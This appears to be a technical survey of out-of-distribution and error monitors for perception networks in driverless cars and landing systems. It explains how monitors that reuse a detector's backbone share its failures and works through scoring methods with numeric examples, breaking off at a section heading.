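# Out-of-distribution monitors that share a backbone with the perception network they check

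## What a perception monitor does and why it often reuses the network

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as which objects are there and where, how the lane runs, and what each pixel belongs to. Driverless cars, drones and automatic landing systems depend on these networks because engineers have no other method that works for some tasks, such as picking out a pedestrian in a colour image. The networks make mistakes, sometimes with high confidence, so engineers add a monitor, a component that runs beside the network and raises an alarm when the network's output shouldn't be trusted. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor looks for inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data, such as those showing a new kind of object or new weather.

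Many monitors use the perception network's internal values as evidence. This adds little computation, and those values do carry information about the network's errors. But a single defect in the network can then both cause an error and keep the monitor from flagging it.

### The pedestrian detector

A car with one front camera might use a network whose most important job is to detect every pedestrian ahead. The first and largest part of the network is the backbone, a stack of layers that turns the image into features, which are the numbers each layer produces. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor for YOLOv8, a common object detector. The monitor reads three grids of YOLOv8's features: 80 by 80 cells for small objects, 40 by 40 for medium ones and 20 by 20 for large ones. Each cell holds 256 or 512 numbers, so the monitor reads about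 2.7 million numbers per image.

The remaining layers turn the features into candidate boxes, each with a raw score, called a logit, for every class of object. A simple function converts the logits into confidences between 0 and 1. The software then discards every box whose confidence falls below a threshold and outputs the rest.

A network error is a wrong output, and two kinds matter here: false boxes, drawn where there is no pedestrian, and missed pedestrians, who get no box. Lowering the detector's threshold reduces misses but can add a great many false boxes. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) tuned a detector's threshold so that it left at most 20% of objects undetected, and it then produced between 43 and 117 false boxes per image on night-time driving scenes.

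A missed pedestrian is also harder to notice than a false box, because the checker has no box to examine. As Taylor and colleagues put it, an undetected person "leaves no trace at run time". According to *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring detectors that use laser scans, the detector may not produce even a low-confidence candidate box in such cases.

### What a monitor reads, and what follows an alarm

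Safety monitors existed before neural networks. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone. Its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser scanner. This rule is not enough on a road, where a car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down for a moving vehicle, because a simple laser reading does not distinguish the two. The car relies on a perception network to distinguish them, so the monitor has to check that network.

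*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) describes monitors that run in parallel with the perception network and read its input, features, output, or some mix of these. Such a monitor does not change the network, so the team does not have to retrain it. A monitor that computes its alarm from the network's features, logits or confidence is a shared-backbone monitor. A separate monitor does not use the network's weights or activations, though it may use the same camera or training data.

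A monitor's alarm is useful only if the car can respond well, whether by slowing down, handing control to a human, or stopping. Ferreira and colleagues find a weakness in each of the usual responses. The standard one is to switch to a simpler backup controller, but it is hard to build one that needs no learned perception. A human driver may take over too late when there are only seconds to react, and an emergency stop on a motorway is itself dangerous. Slowing down is the mildest response in the pedestrian case, but it is still a problem if false alarms trigger it every few minutes.

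A miss occurs when the monitor should raise an alarm but doesn't. The term describes the monitor, and "undetected pedestrian" is clearer for the network's error. The conditional miss rate is the share of network errors on which the monitor raises no alarm, and coverage is one minus that rate. A joint failure is a network error and a miss on the same input, and it is the event that puts the pedestrian in danger.

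### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

There are two criteria for when a monitor should raise an alarm: the input is unlike the training data, or the network is wrong about that input. Much of the research tests monitors against the first criterion in the hope that they will also meet the second. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the two separately.

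A network's scope is the set of inputs *x* for which its output *f(x)* equals the true answer Ω(*x*). All other inputs are out-of-model-scope. A perfect error monitor raises an alarm exactly on the out-of-model-scope inputs, while a perfect OOD monitor raises one exactly when *x* lies outside the training distribution. The second definition doesn't depend on *f*, so replacing the network with another one trained on the same images leaves the perfect OOD monitor unchanged but almost certainly changes the perfect error monitor.

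An input can be OOD without causing the network to make an error. Suppose all the training images came from clear days. In light fog, every image is OOD, but the network may still put a box around the woman on the crossing. An alarm would then be correct about the input but would not help the car. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a similar case with a runway detector for landing aircraft. They added artificial fog to 2,212 synthetic test images. In the heaviest fog the network erred on 29.3% of images, compared with 20.2% without fog, so it was still right on 70.7%. Their OOD monitor used only simple image properties such as brightness and the amount of edges. It caught nearly all the errors, but it also rejected almost all the images that the network had handled correctly. The correctly handled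 images it rejected made up 66.6% of the test set.

The effect of a shift also depends on which objects the network is detecting. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them on OOD images taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Detection scores fell by up to 62.9% at night. Across conditions, they fell comparatively little for cars and most for buses.

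Conversely, errors on familiar input are common. Suppose a man stands half hidden behind a parked van on an ordinary street on a bright afternoon. The training set holds thousands of streets like this one, but the network gives no box for him. An OOD monitor correctly raises no alarm, because it checks only whether the input is unfamiliar. The detector that Zimmermann and colleagues used was trained on photos from the COCO dataset, yet it found only 64.3% of the people in COCO's validation images at a confidence threshold of 0.5. (COCO is not a driving dataset, so this is not a rate for streets.) On a set of bad-weather images it found 66.1%. The two sets contain different pictures, so the comparison does not show that bad weather is harmless, but it is a reason not to treat unfamiliar input as a sign that the network is wrong.

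Guérin and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge a monitor by the network errors it catches. In most of their tests, even a flawless OOD detector let through more than 7% of those errors. They also object that OOD has no sharp boundary, since a photograph that is gradually brightened does not leave the training distribution at any particular step. Both points seem right. An OOD alarm can still be justified as a precaution. Dario and colleagues argue that if heavy corruption is rare, a system can refuse nearly all corrupted images without losing much. For objects outside the network's list of classes, being OOD and being misclassified also largely coincide, since a classifier with no class for moose cannot label a moose correctly.

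"Out-of-model-scope" has at least three uses. For Guérin and colleagues, it means that the network is wrong. Dario and colleagues apply it to any monitor that reads the network's inner layers or output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses it for an input whose internal representation in the network lacks the features that the last layers rely on, which could happen even when the network's answer is right. The term "network error" avoids this ambiguity.

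### Why builders reuse the network

Reusing the network saves time, because the car has to run the backbone on every frame anyway and the monitor adds only a small calculation. Zimmermann and colleagues instead ran a second, general-purpose image model called DINO next to the detector. DINO has 86 million parameters, and the part they trained to compare the two models has 2.6 million. They report significant overhead, nearly all of it from the two backbones, and suggest checking only every few frames of a video. That would reduce the overhead, but a pedestrian could step off the kerb between two checks.

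Ferreira and colleagues note that reading the network's outputs adds almost no computing load, but storing and comparing whole layers of features can be too demanding for a small onboard computer.

The better reason to reuse the network is that its features carry some information about how it processed the image. Two networks trained on the same images fail on different inputs because their weights differ, but a monitor that reads only the image would raise identical alarms for both. The runway study supports reusing the network, at least on ordinary images. One monitor checked whether the logits of each detection fell within the range of earlier correct detections, and it caught errors on 4.0% of the images. The image-property monitor caught errors on 4.1%, but it needlessly rejected 15.0% of images, compared with 6.6% for the logit monitor. Both monitors missed about 80% of the images on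 which the network erred, which made up 20.2% of the total.

### The worry about a shared cause

In a safety argument, the documented case that a system is safe enough to use, the monitor typically serves as a second line of defence. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian in one encounter out of 1,000, and the monitor raises no alarm in one in 100 of those failures, both fail together once in 100,000 encounters. This hundredfold improvement depends on the monitor keeping its one-in-100 miss rate on the inputs where the network has already failed.

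In Dario and colleagues' test with their heaviest artificial noise, the runway network erred on 81.6% of images, and the logit monitor raised a justified alarm on only 4.7% of all images, a conditional miss rate of about 94%. At that rate, the car above would have 94 joint failures in 100,000 encounters, and the monitor would add little protection. They attribute the misses to the monitor's tie to the network, which makes it more sensitive to whatever disturbs the network. There may also be a simpler reason: the monitor examines the logits of detected boxes, so it had little to examine if the noise wiped out the boxes. The image-property monitor caught every error in that test, but only by rejecting every image.

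A monitor that shares the network's backbone lacks what safety engineers call independence. Two parts are independent if no shared cause can make both fail and a failure in one cannot lead to a failure in the other. A dirty lens is a shared cause, since it spoils the image for the network and for any monitor that uses the same camera. A failure can also spread from the backbone to the monitor. If the backbone produces nearly the same features for a person in a dark coat as for the wall behind her, the monitor receives features that barely distinguish the two.

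A separate monitor is not automatically independent of the perception network, because it may have learned from the same photographs, with the same gaps. A monitor that shares the network's backbone may still catch an error that arises in the last layers, if the features it reads are sound. Independence depends on the type of failure, so calling a monitor independent means little without naming that type.

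### AUROC and FPR95

Papers rarely report the conditional miss rate. They usually report two other numbers that measure how well a monitor's score separates two groups of inputs.

AUROC summarizes a monitor's performance across all possible alarm thresholds. Suppose a monitor gives four clear images the scores 1, 2, 3 and 6, and two foggy images the scores 5 and 7, where higher means stranger. The foggy image has the higher score in seven of the eight possible pairs of one foggy and one clear image, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

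FPR95 measures a monitor at a single threshold. If the threshold is set so that 95 of 100 clear images pass without an alarm, and 20 of 50 foggy images also pass, the FPR95 is 40%. Lower is better. Some authors instead report the 60% of foggy images that the monitor stopped. Zimmermann and colleagues use "5% FPR" differently, to mean a setting at which the monitor rejects 5% of the safe images.

An AUROC depends on which two groups of images are being compared. Zimmermann and colleagues ran three established OOD methods on YOLOv8's features to separate COCO images with an undetected person from images without one. The AUROC was between 0.525 and 0.543, barely above chance. These methods do very well at detecting images unlike the training data in classification benchmarks, but the builder of a pedestrian monitor would have learned almost nothing from a high AUROC on such a benchmark.

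### What to ask of a given monitor

Someone who has to build or approve such a monitor needs answers to these questions:

- Does an alarm mean that the input is unfamiliar or that the output is wrong, and did the tests measure the same thing?
- Which parts does the monitor share with the network, down to the camera and the training images?
- For the errors that matter most, here a pedestrian without a box, do the features still contain any sign of the problem?
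- On inputs where the network is wrong, how often is the monitor silent, and who chose those inputs?
- How many false alarms come with that coverage, and can the vehicle slow down or stop that often?
- What would a more separate checker cost in delay and hardware, and which shared causes would it actually remove?
- How much of the measured benefit can go into the safety argument, and for which conditions?

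## Tracing what the monitor takes from the network

Schotschneider and colleagues divide the network into two parts. Φ turns the input *x* into internal values *z* = Φ(*x*), and Ψ turns those into the output *y* = Ψ(*z*). A monitor that reads *z* inherits every defect in Φ but none in Ψ. If two images produce the same *z*, the monitor raises an alarm for both or for neither, whatever formula it applies.

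The tracing takes four steps.

1. Write down the chain from the lens to the final list of boxes. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, a tutorial, give the usual one: the camera forms an image, preprocessing cleans or compresses it, the network runs, and post-processing tidies the result. For a detector, post-processing includes a filter that deletes the lower-scoring of two overlapping boxes.
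2. Mark each place where the monitor takes a value from the chain.
3. List everything before each mark, layer by layer. The word "backbone" alone is too coarse, because a monitor that reads the second block doesn't depend on the tenth.
4. List the data that fixed the network's weights, and then the data that fixed the monitor's own numbers, such as its averages, stored patterns and alarm threshold. Anything on both lists is shared, although nobody will find it in a diagram of the running car.

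The rest of this section works backwards through the chain, from the logits to the early layers.

### Scores from the logits

A monitor that reads the logits shares every layer with the network. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability. Softmax turns logits *x*₁, *x*₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ)

The monitor takes the largest *p*ᵢ and raises an alarm if it falls below a threshold. The energy score uses the denominator alone, log Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ), and again a low value is suspicious. (Many papers print it with a minus sign, which reverses the direction.)

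Suppose a three-class classifier gives an image the logits (6, 1, 0). The exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 407.1. The maximum softmax probability is 403.4/407.1 = 0.991, and the energy score is log 407.1 = 6.01. A second image with logits (2, 1, 0) gets 0.665 and 2.41, so it is more doubtful by both scores.

The two scores differ on logits (6, 5, 4). Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same as in (2, 1, 0), so it gives 0.665 again. The energy score is 6.41, higher than for the confident first image, because it also depends on the overall level of the logits.

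Softmax can be badly overconfident on unfamiliar images. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan trained classifiers on handwritten digits and then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. About 4,000 received a digit label with a probability between 0.95 and 1. A common remedy is to divide all logits by a constant *T* above 1 before the softmax. With *T* = 3, the logits (6, 1, 0) give a top probability of 0.755 and (2, 1, 0) give 0.448. A threshold of 0.6, which both images passed without the scaling, then rejects the second. In their experiment, the same *T* and threshold filtered out a large part of the clothing pictures.

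Dividing by *T* gives the monitor no information beyond the logits. ODIN adds a step that makes the monitor depend even more on the network. It computes how the top score would change with each pixel, shifts the image slightly in the direction that raises that score, and runs the network again. The score of a familiar image is expected to rise more than that of an unfamiliar one. The extra step requires a backward pass and another forward pass through the same weights.

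A detector such as YOLOv8 usually gives each class its own confidence, 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)), instead of a softmax over all classes. The builder has to decide whether the monitor reads every candidate box or only the boxes left after post-processing. A monitor that reads only the remaining boxes also depends on the confidence threshold and the overlap filter, and it has no box to score for an undetected pedestrian. *TRIM* tests one crude monitor of this kind, whose alarm score rises as the highest box confidence in a laser scan falls. Its AUROC for scans with a missed object was 0.436, worse than chance, probably because these scans tend to contain more objects, so at least one usually gets a high confidence.

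### Scores from the last features

A monitor can also read the features that the last layer turns into logits. That layer may reduce several hundred features to a few logits, so many changes in the features leave the logits unchanged. The monitor can detect these changes, and it does not depend on the last layer's weights.

Most monitors first shrink the detector's feature grids to a short list of numbers. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026), a monitor for camera-based detectors, averages each channel (one of the numbers that each cell holds) over the whole grid. *TRIM* keeps five statistics per channel: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. A small pedestrian who covers 20 of the 6,400 cells in an 80 by 80 grid contributes about 0.3% of the average. The maximum could preserve her response, but only in channels where nothing else in the scene produces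 a stronger one.

**Mahalanobis distance.** For a single feature, a monitor can count how many standard deviations a value lies from the training average and raise an alarm beyond three. About 99.7% of values from a bell curve fall inside that range. This test ignores correlations between features. Suppose two features both average 5 on the training images, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. Image A has the features (7, 7) and image B has (7, 3). Each value is two standard deviations from its average, so the test passes both images.

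The Mahalanobis distance corrects for the correlation. With feature vector *z*, mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is

*d* = √((*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ))

If *a* and *b* are the two deviations from 5, this becomes *d*² = (*a*² − 1.6*ab* + *b*²)/0.36 in the example. Image A has *a* = *b* = 2, so *d*² = 4.4 and *d* = 2.1. Image B has *a* = 2 and *b* = −2, so *d*² = 40 and *d* = 6.3. Only B is strange, because its features moved in opposite directions. Monitors for classifiers usually compute one mean per class and take the distance to the nearest mean, so they need the training labels as well as the images.

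A nearest-neighbour monitor stores the training features themselves, instead of assuming, as the Mahalanobis distance does, that normal features form an ellipse. If the stored points are (4, 4), (5, 5) and (6, 6), image A lies 1.41 from its closest neighbour and image B lies 2.83 from its own. Real monitors average over more neighbours. *TRIM* uses the mean squared distance to the 50 nearest training scans in which the detector missed nothing. The training set has 19,467 such scans of 3,200 numbers each, so storing them all would take about 62 million numbers, or 250 megabytes at four bytes per number.

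**The residual outside the main components.** Features usually vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. In the example, 90% of the variation lies along the diagonal where the two features are equal. The residual is the part of an image's deviation that lies outside the main directions. It is 0 for image A and 2.83 for image B.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines this residual with the logits. It multiplies the residual by a constant to make it comparable in size to a logit, then adds the result to the list as if it were one more class. The softmax probability of that extra class is the alarm score. Suppose the constant is 2 and both images have the logits (6, 1, 0). Image A gets a virtual logit of 0 and a score of 0.002. Image B gets a virtual logit of 5.66 and a score of 0.41. The maximum softmax probability of the original logits is 0.991 for both. The drawback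 is that ViM reads the network at two points, so it depends on the last layer again.

All these methods compare a new image with training images using features from the same backbone, so any feature the backbone doesn't extract is missing from both sides of the comparison.

### Stored activation patterns

A coarser method records only which neurons are on. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so each neuron's output is either zero (off) or positive (on). *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) records this as a string of 0s and 1s. After training, the method runs the training images through the network again and stores, for each class, the patterns of the images the network classified correctly. At run time, the monitor raises an alarm if the new image's pattern is not in the list for the predicted class.

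An exact match is too strict, so the monitor accepts any pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ positions (the Hamming distance). If the list holds 1011, the pattern 1001 passes at γ = 1 and 0001 does not. The number of accepted patterns grows quickly with γ. With 21 neurons, a single stored pattern at γ = 3 admits 1,562 of about 2.1 million possible patterns.

Their traffic-sign test is mainly of historical interest because the network was small. The network had 99.98% accuracy on its training images and 96.73% on validation images. They built the monitor only for the stop-sign class, using the quarter of the 84 neurons in the layer before the logits that had the most influence on that class.

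| Tolerance γ | Images with an alarm | Share of those alarms on misclassified images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the share of images on which the monitor caught an error, which was 3.3% at γ = 0 and 2.5% at γ = 3. Alarms on correctly classified images fell from 29.6% to 2.1%. The extra tolerance therefore removed nearly all the false alarms but also lost a quarter of the caught errors. The conditional miss rate at γ = 3 was at least 25%, and higher if the monitor had already missed some errors at γ = 0. These percentages may be imprecise, because they fit a sample of only 240 images, in which the caught errors would have fallen from eight to six.

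At γ = 0, a third of ordinary validation images produced a pattern that no correctly classified training image had produced. A network that fits its training images almost perfectly can treat them differently from new images of the same kind, and any monitor whose definition of "normal" comes from training images inherits that difference.

Cheng and colleagues point out that an alarm from this monitor always means the pattern lies outside the stored region, and they expect this to make certification easier. But an alarm doesn't guarantee that the network made a mistake, and 45% of the alarms at γ = 3 fell on correctly classified images. The absence of an alarm guarantees even less, because a network can make a mistake while its neurons form a familiar pattern.

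### Extra heads on one backbone

A builder can also give the network two final parts, or heads, and raise an alarm when they disagree. Intel's *Situation Monitor*, by Qutub, Paulitsch and colleagues, does this with DINO-DETR, a detector that shares only a name with the image model DINO. They duplicate the detector's last three layers, which turn internal values into boxes and classes, and the detector outputs the average of the two heads.

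Duplicating the head did not help on its own, because both heads learned similar representations. Qutub and colleagues had to add terms to the training objective. One term rewards the heads for agreeing on the position of real objects, another rewards disagreement where there is no object, and a third pushes their class logits apart. The monitor therefore has to be trained with the network and can't be added to a finished detector.

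The alarm score uses only the boxes. For each box, let *c* be the distance between the two predicted centres and *s* the sum of the squared differences in width and height. The score is the average over all boxes of √(*c* · *c̄* · *s* · *s̄*), where *c̄* and *s̄* are the averages for the image. If the centres differ by 3 pixels across and 4 down, and the width and height by 1 and 2 pixels, then *c* = 5 and *s* = 5. If all 100 boxes in an image have these differences, the score is 25. If only one box does and the two heads' predictions match on the other 99, the score is 0.0025, so a disagreement about a single pedestrian has almost no effect on it.

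This suits the monitor's purpose, which is to detect when the whole scene is unfamiliar. With a detector trained on KITTI, a set of German street scenes, the score separated KITTI images from COCO's everyday photographs with an AUROC of 0.983. Qutub and colleagues wanted no alarm on other driving datasets, and the scores for three of them overlapped with those for KITTI. They did not measure how well the detector worked on those datasets. If the monitor raises no alarm, the car is probably on a street, but that is little evidence that the detector has found the people there.

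### Predictors trained on the network's errors

The methods so far define what is normal and flag departures from it. An error predictor is instead a small network trained on labelled examples of the detector's mistakes to predict those mistakes directly.

In *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) describe the usual way to build a monitor for a camera-based object detector. They split a driving dataset 60/20/20 and train the detector on the largest part. They then freeze the detector, run it on the two smaller parts and compare its boxes with the labels to mark each frame "error" or "no error". They train an error predictor on one of these parts and test it on the other. The predictor needs images the detector has not trained on, because a detector makes fewer mistakes on its training images. Their predictor reads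 the last backbone layer after the smallest activations are set to zero. On BDD, a large and varied driving dataset, it reduced the share of missed errors by 9 to 17 percentage points compared with earlier monitors.

The definition of an error determines what such a predictor can learn. This study marked a frame as an error when its mean average precision, a detection score averaged over the classes, fell below 0.5. If a frame holds several cars and three people, and the detector finds all the cars but only two of the people, the score is about 0.83, so the predictor is trained to treat the frame as error-free. Later work, including Keser and Knoll's, marks a frame as an error if the detector missed even one object.

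#### Which layer to read

Most early predictors read the last backbone layer. This works less well for detectors that use lidar, the laser scanner on many test vehicles. In *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) found that far fewer than 1% of the values in the last layer were nonzero, because a laser scan is mostly empty space. Feeding the predictor earlier layers improved error detection but required more computation.

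*TRIM* gives figures for each layer of CenterPoint, a common lidar detector. Its predictor uses four scans covering 1.5 seconds to estimate whether the detector has missed an object in the latest scan.

| Layers read | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First block | 0.661 |
| Second block | 0.694 |
| Neck (layers after the backbone that merge coarse and fine grids) | 0.637 |
| First and second block | 0.704 |
| All three | 0.692 |

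Adding the neck made the predictor worse. Even the best version is a weak monitor, because catching 95% of the scans with a missed object would also trigger alarms on 76% of the scans without one.

The results differ for cameras. Keser and Knoll's predictor reads all four stages of ResNet-50, a standard backbone, and learns an attention weight for each. The first stage got almost no weight. The second stage got half of the weight on KITTI, and the third got about two thirds on BDD100K. These weights are only a rough guide to how much the predictor relies on each stage, since they describe one step inside it and don't enter its output directly.

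Reading several stages instead of only the last one raised the AUROC on KITTI from 0.793 to 0.842 with Faster R-CNN and from 0.891 to 0.912 with DETR. For DETR, however, the four-stage predictor had a conditional miss rate of 21% at the chosen thresholds, compared with 6% for the predictor that reads only the last stage. Keser and Knoll attribute this to DETR making few errors on KITTI, which leaves the labels imbalanced. The choice between the two DETR predictors depends on whether a builder prioritizes AUROC or miss rate. Ferreira and colleagues say that researchers have not agreed on which layers to monitor, and these results don't settle the question.

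#### What early reading changes

A predictor that reads only the first two blocks shares only those blocks with the perception network, so a defect in the neck or the final layers cannot corrupt its input. But it also gets no information about what those later layers computed, so it can only learn which scenes the network tends to get wrong.

One of *TRIM*'s results fits this reading. With all three sets of layers, its predictor had an AUROC of 0.687 when forecasting errors 1.5 seconds ahead and 0.692 when predicting them for the current scan. A monitor that spotted the failure itself should do much worse at forecasting, whereas one that recognised crowded or sparsely scanned scenes should do about equally well, because such scenes last for several seconds. *TRIM* acknowledges that persistent errors may also contribute.

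Whether the features hold enough information to reveal a particular kind of error is a separate question, which a builder has to test.

### The rest of the inventory

The reading point settles which layers the two share. Seven further items belong on the list.

Every method above stores at least a threshold, and some also store a mean, a list of patterns or a trained predictor, all fitted to one particular set of weights. Retraining the network changes what its features mean, so the team has to rebuild the monitor. A release that pairs a new network with an old monitor may run without any visible fault.

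**Training images.** The monitor often takes its reference from the images used to train the network. Holding some back for the monitor, as Yatbaz and colleagues did, gives it new frames, but they come from the same cities, seasons and cars. If the dataset has no wheelchair users at night, the held-back part has none either.

**Labels.** The detector and the monitor both learn from annotators' mistakes. Keser and Knoll show KITTI frames in which the detector correctly found distant vehicles or a bicycle that the labels omitted. Their monitor raised an alarm, which the evaluation counted as false. Omissions are more dangerous when the detector misses the objects too. If annotators regularly skip people half hidden behind parked vans, the detector learns to ignore them. The monitor's training data then mark those frames as "no error", so the monitor learns not to raise an alarm. The labelling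 rule can leave gaps too. *TRIM* counts a missed object only if it lies within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side, so its predictor never learned to flag a missed child on a pavement 7 metres to the side.

Most systems shrink the image during preprocessing, before passing it to the network. A monitor that uses the network's features works from the shrunken image, and so does any separate monitor that takes its input from the same step.

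**Sensor.** Besides a dirty lens, glare and a misaligned camera are shared causes.

**Processor.** The network and the monitor usually run on one chip. Sharing features can help the monitor detect hardware faults. Schotschneider and colleagues list a monitor by Geissler and colleagues that checks activations for silent data corruption, in which hardware faults alter values without stopping the program. A separate monitor would not have access to those values. Timing is the greater concern. At 10 frames per second and 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 1.4 metres between frames. If the network stalls, a monitor that waits for its features raises no alarm, so the vehicle should treat a late answer from the monitor as an alarm.

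**Data for the alarm threshold.** Developers choose the threshold, or the tolerance γ, using a particular set of images. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka used a validation set that they expected to resemble operation. If that set has no winter images and the car drives in winter, the threshold may be too high or too low. Reusing the validation images for other choices, such as picking the best version of the network, makes the monitor look better than it is. *TRIM* chose its settings on one set of scenes, where the AUROC was 0.736, and reported 0.704 on held-out scenes. The drop may be partly because the held-out scenes were harder.

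### Which monitor shares what

Every monitor type below normally shares the network's camera and processor, and its builder normally sets its threshold on images from the same dataset. All but the last also share the network's preprocessing. The table therefore covers the items that differ.

| Monitor type | Network layers it depends on | Does it reuse the training images? | Does it reuse the labels? |
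|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, energy | All | Only through the weights | Only through the weights |
| Mahalanobis distance | Up to the features it reads | Yes, for the mean and covariance | Yes, if it keeps one mean per class |
| Nearest neighbours | Up to the features it reads | Yes, it stores their features | Yes, if it stores only images without errors |
| ViM | All | Yes, for the main directions and the constant | Only through the weights |
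| Activation patterns | Up to the layer it records | Yes, it stores their patterns | Yes, it stores only correctly classified images |
| Two heads (Situation Monitor) | All except the duplicated last layers | Yes, both heads train on them | Yes |
| Error predictor, last backbone layer | The whole backbone | Usually other images from the same dataset | Yes, labels from the same annotators |
| Error predictor, early layers | The first blocks | Usually other images from the same dataset | Yes, labels from the same annotators |
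| Image properties such as brightness (a separate monitor) | None | Yes, for the normal range | No |

For the pedestrian detector, suppose the car has one front camera that records images 1,920 pixels wide. The software shrinks them to 640 pixels and passes them to YOLOv8. The monitor is an error predictor that takes YOLOv8's three feature grids as input and raises an alarm when it predicts that the detector has missed a person. The team trained it on held-out frames from the detector's own dataset.

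| Item | Shared? | A defect that could hide a pedestrian | What the monitor has to work with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Yes | A smear covers the kerb | The same smear |
| Preprocessing | Yes | A person 24 pixels tall shrinks to 8, the height of one cell in the finest grid | The same 8 pixels |
| Layers up to the three grids | Yes | A dark coat and the wall behind it give nearly equal features | Those features |
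| Final layers | No | The features are sound, but the logit for "person" comes out too low | Sound features, so an alarm is possible |
| Confidence threshold and overlap filter | No | The filter deletes one of two people walking side by side | Features of both people, so an alarm is possible |
| Training images | Same dataset, different frames | The dataset has no wheelchair users at night | No example of this error to learn from |
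| Labels | Yes | Annotators skipped people behind parked vans | Training frames wrongly marked "no error" |
| Processor | Yes | The chip overheats and a frame arrives late | Late features, or none |
| Data for the alarm threshold | Same dataset | The team set the threshold on dry days, and rain lowers the predictor's scores | A threshold that is now too high |

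## Testing whether the network's features can reveal the problem

The monitor can raise a useful alarm only if the layers it shares with the perception network still contain some sign of the error, and a list of those layers does not show whether they do.

### Two images with the same features

In the earlier example, let photo *x*₁ show the bare wall and photo *x*₂ show the same wall with a woman in a dark coat in front of it. Suppose the backbone Φ gives both photos the same features *z*.

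1. The final layers receive the same *z*, so the network gives the same output for both photos, with no box for a pedestrian. This is right for *x*₁ and wrong for *x*₂.
2. The monitor computes its score from *z*, so both photos get the same score.
3. The team set the alarm threshold so that ordinary images such as *x*₁ pass.
4. So *x*₂ passes too, and the car gets a wrong answer without an alarm.

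The argument applies to both a simple distance measure and a large trained error predictor. To detect the woman, the team would also have to raise an alarm at the bare wall, which would mean false alarms at every dark wall. The argument does not apply to a monitor that also reads the image, or an earlier layer at which the two photos still differ.

Exactly equal features are rare, so the useful version concerns nearly equal ones. A score *s* has Lipschitz constant *K* if

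|*s*(*z*₁) − *s*(*z*₂)| ≤ *K* ‖*z*₁ − *z*₂‖

for all pairs of features, which means that a small step in the features can change the score only a little. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, give constants for several common scores. For the distance to the nearest stored neighbours, *K* is at most 1. In the earlier example with stored points (4, 4), (5, 5) and (6, 6), an image with features (7, 7) scored 1.41. Any image whose features lie within 0.5 of (7, 7) therefore scores at most 1.91, and with a threshold of 2.5 it passes.

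The Mahalanobis distance can react more strongly, because it magnifies differences along directions in which normal images hardly vary. With the earlier correlation of 0.8, *K* is 2.24, so the same step of 0.5 could change the distance by up to 1.1. Yang and colleagues note that practical versions add a constant to the covariance matrix before inverting it, which limits the magnification. A trained error predictor can have a far larger *K*, in which case the bound hardly limits how much its output can change. Such a predictor can use a tiny difference between wall and coat if the difference is consistent and larger than the variation from frame to frame.

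The argument does not cover errors that arise after the features are computed, such as too low a logit for "person", because the woman's features may still differ clearly from the wall's. It also does not cover a monitor that misses her because it averages the feature grid. The builder can fix that by using a finer summary of the features, without changing the network.

An input that someone has crafted to fool the network may also quiet a monitor that reads the same features.

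### How a backbone loses the evidence

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) uses the term feature collapse for a backbone's mapping of OOD inputs into the region of feature space that familiar inputs occupy. This happens because training rewards the network only for telling its own classes apart, so nothing in training makes it keep other information about the input.

Test accuracy does not reveal the problem. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) trained two small networks on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes. Both reached about 99% accuracy, but one produced strongly correlated features for the two classes, which makes any uncertainty estimate built on those features unreliable.

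Yang and colleagues studied a severe form of feature loss in networks trained on one kind of picture, such as tissue slides or satellite images. The training images all share a sensor and a visual style, which carry no information about the class, so the network tends to discard them. Features vary both between class averages and within each class. With *C* classes, the averages differ along at most *C* − 1 directions. If training eliminates the variation within classes, a 10-class network's 2,048 features vary along at most nine directions.

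On six of eight datasets, the number of directions the features effectively used was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. It was about 62 times the number of classes for photos of rocks and about 13 times for photos of rubbish, because pictures within a class differed so much. Even extreme shifts could leave the FPR95 above 50%.

In 38 of 40 tests with ordinary training, though, the OOD images still had more of their features' energy outside the main directions than the normal images did. The usual scores make poor use of that energy, but Yang and colleagues do not claim that no score could use it. A fleet with one camera model in one region might suffer a mild version of this collapse. That is a guess, since their networks were classifiers and streets vary more than tissue slides.

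### The oracle test of Li and colleagues

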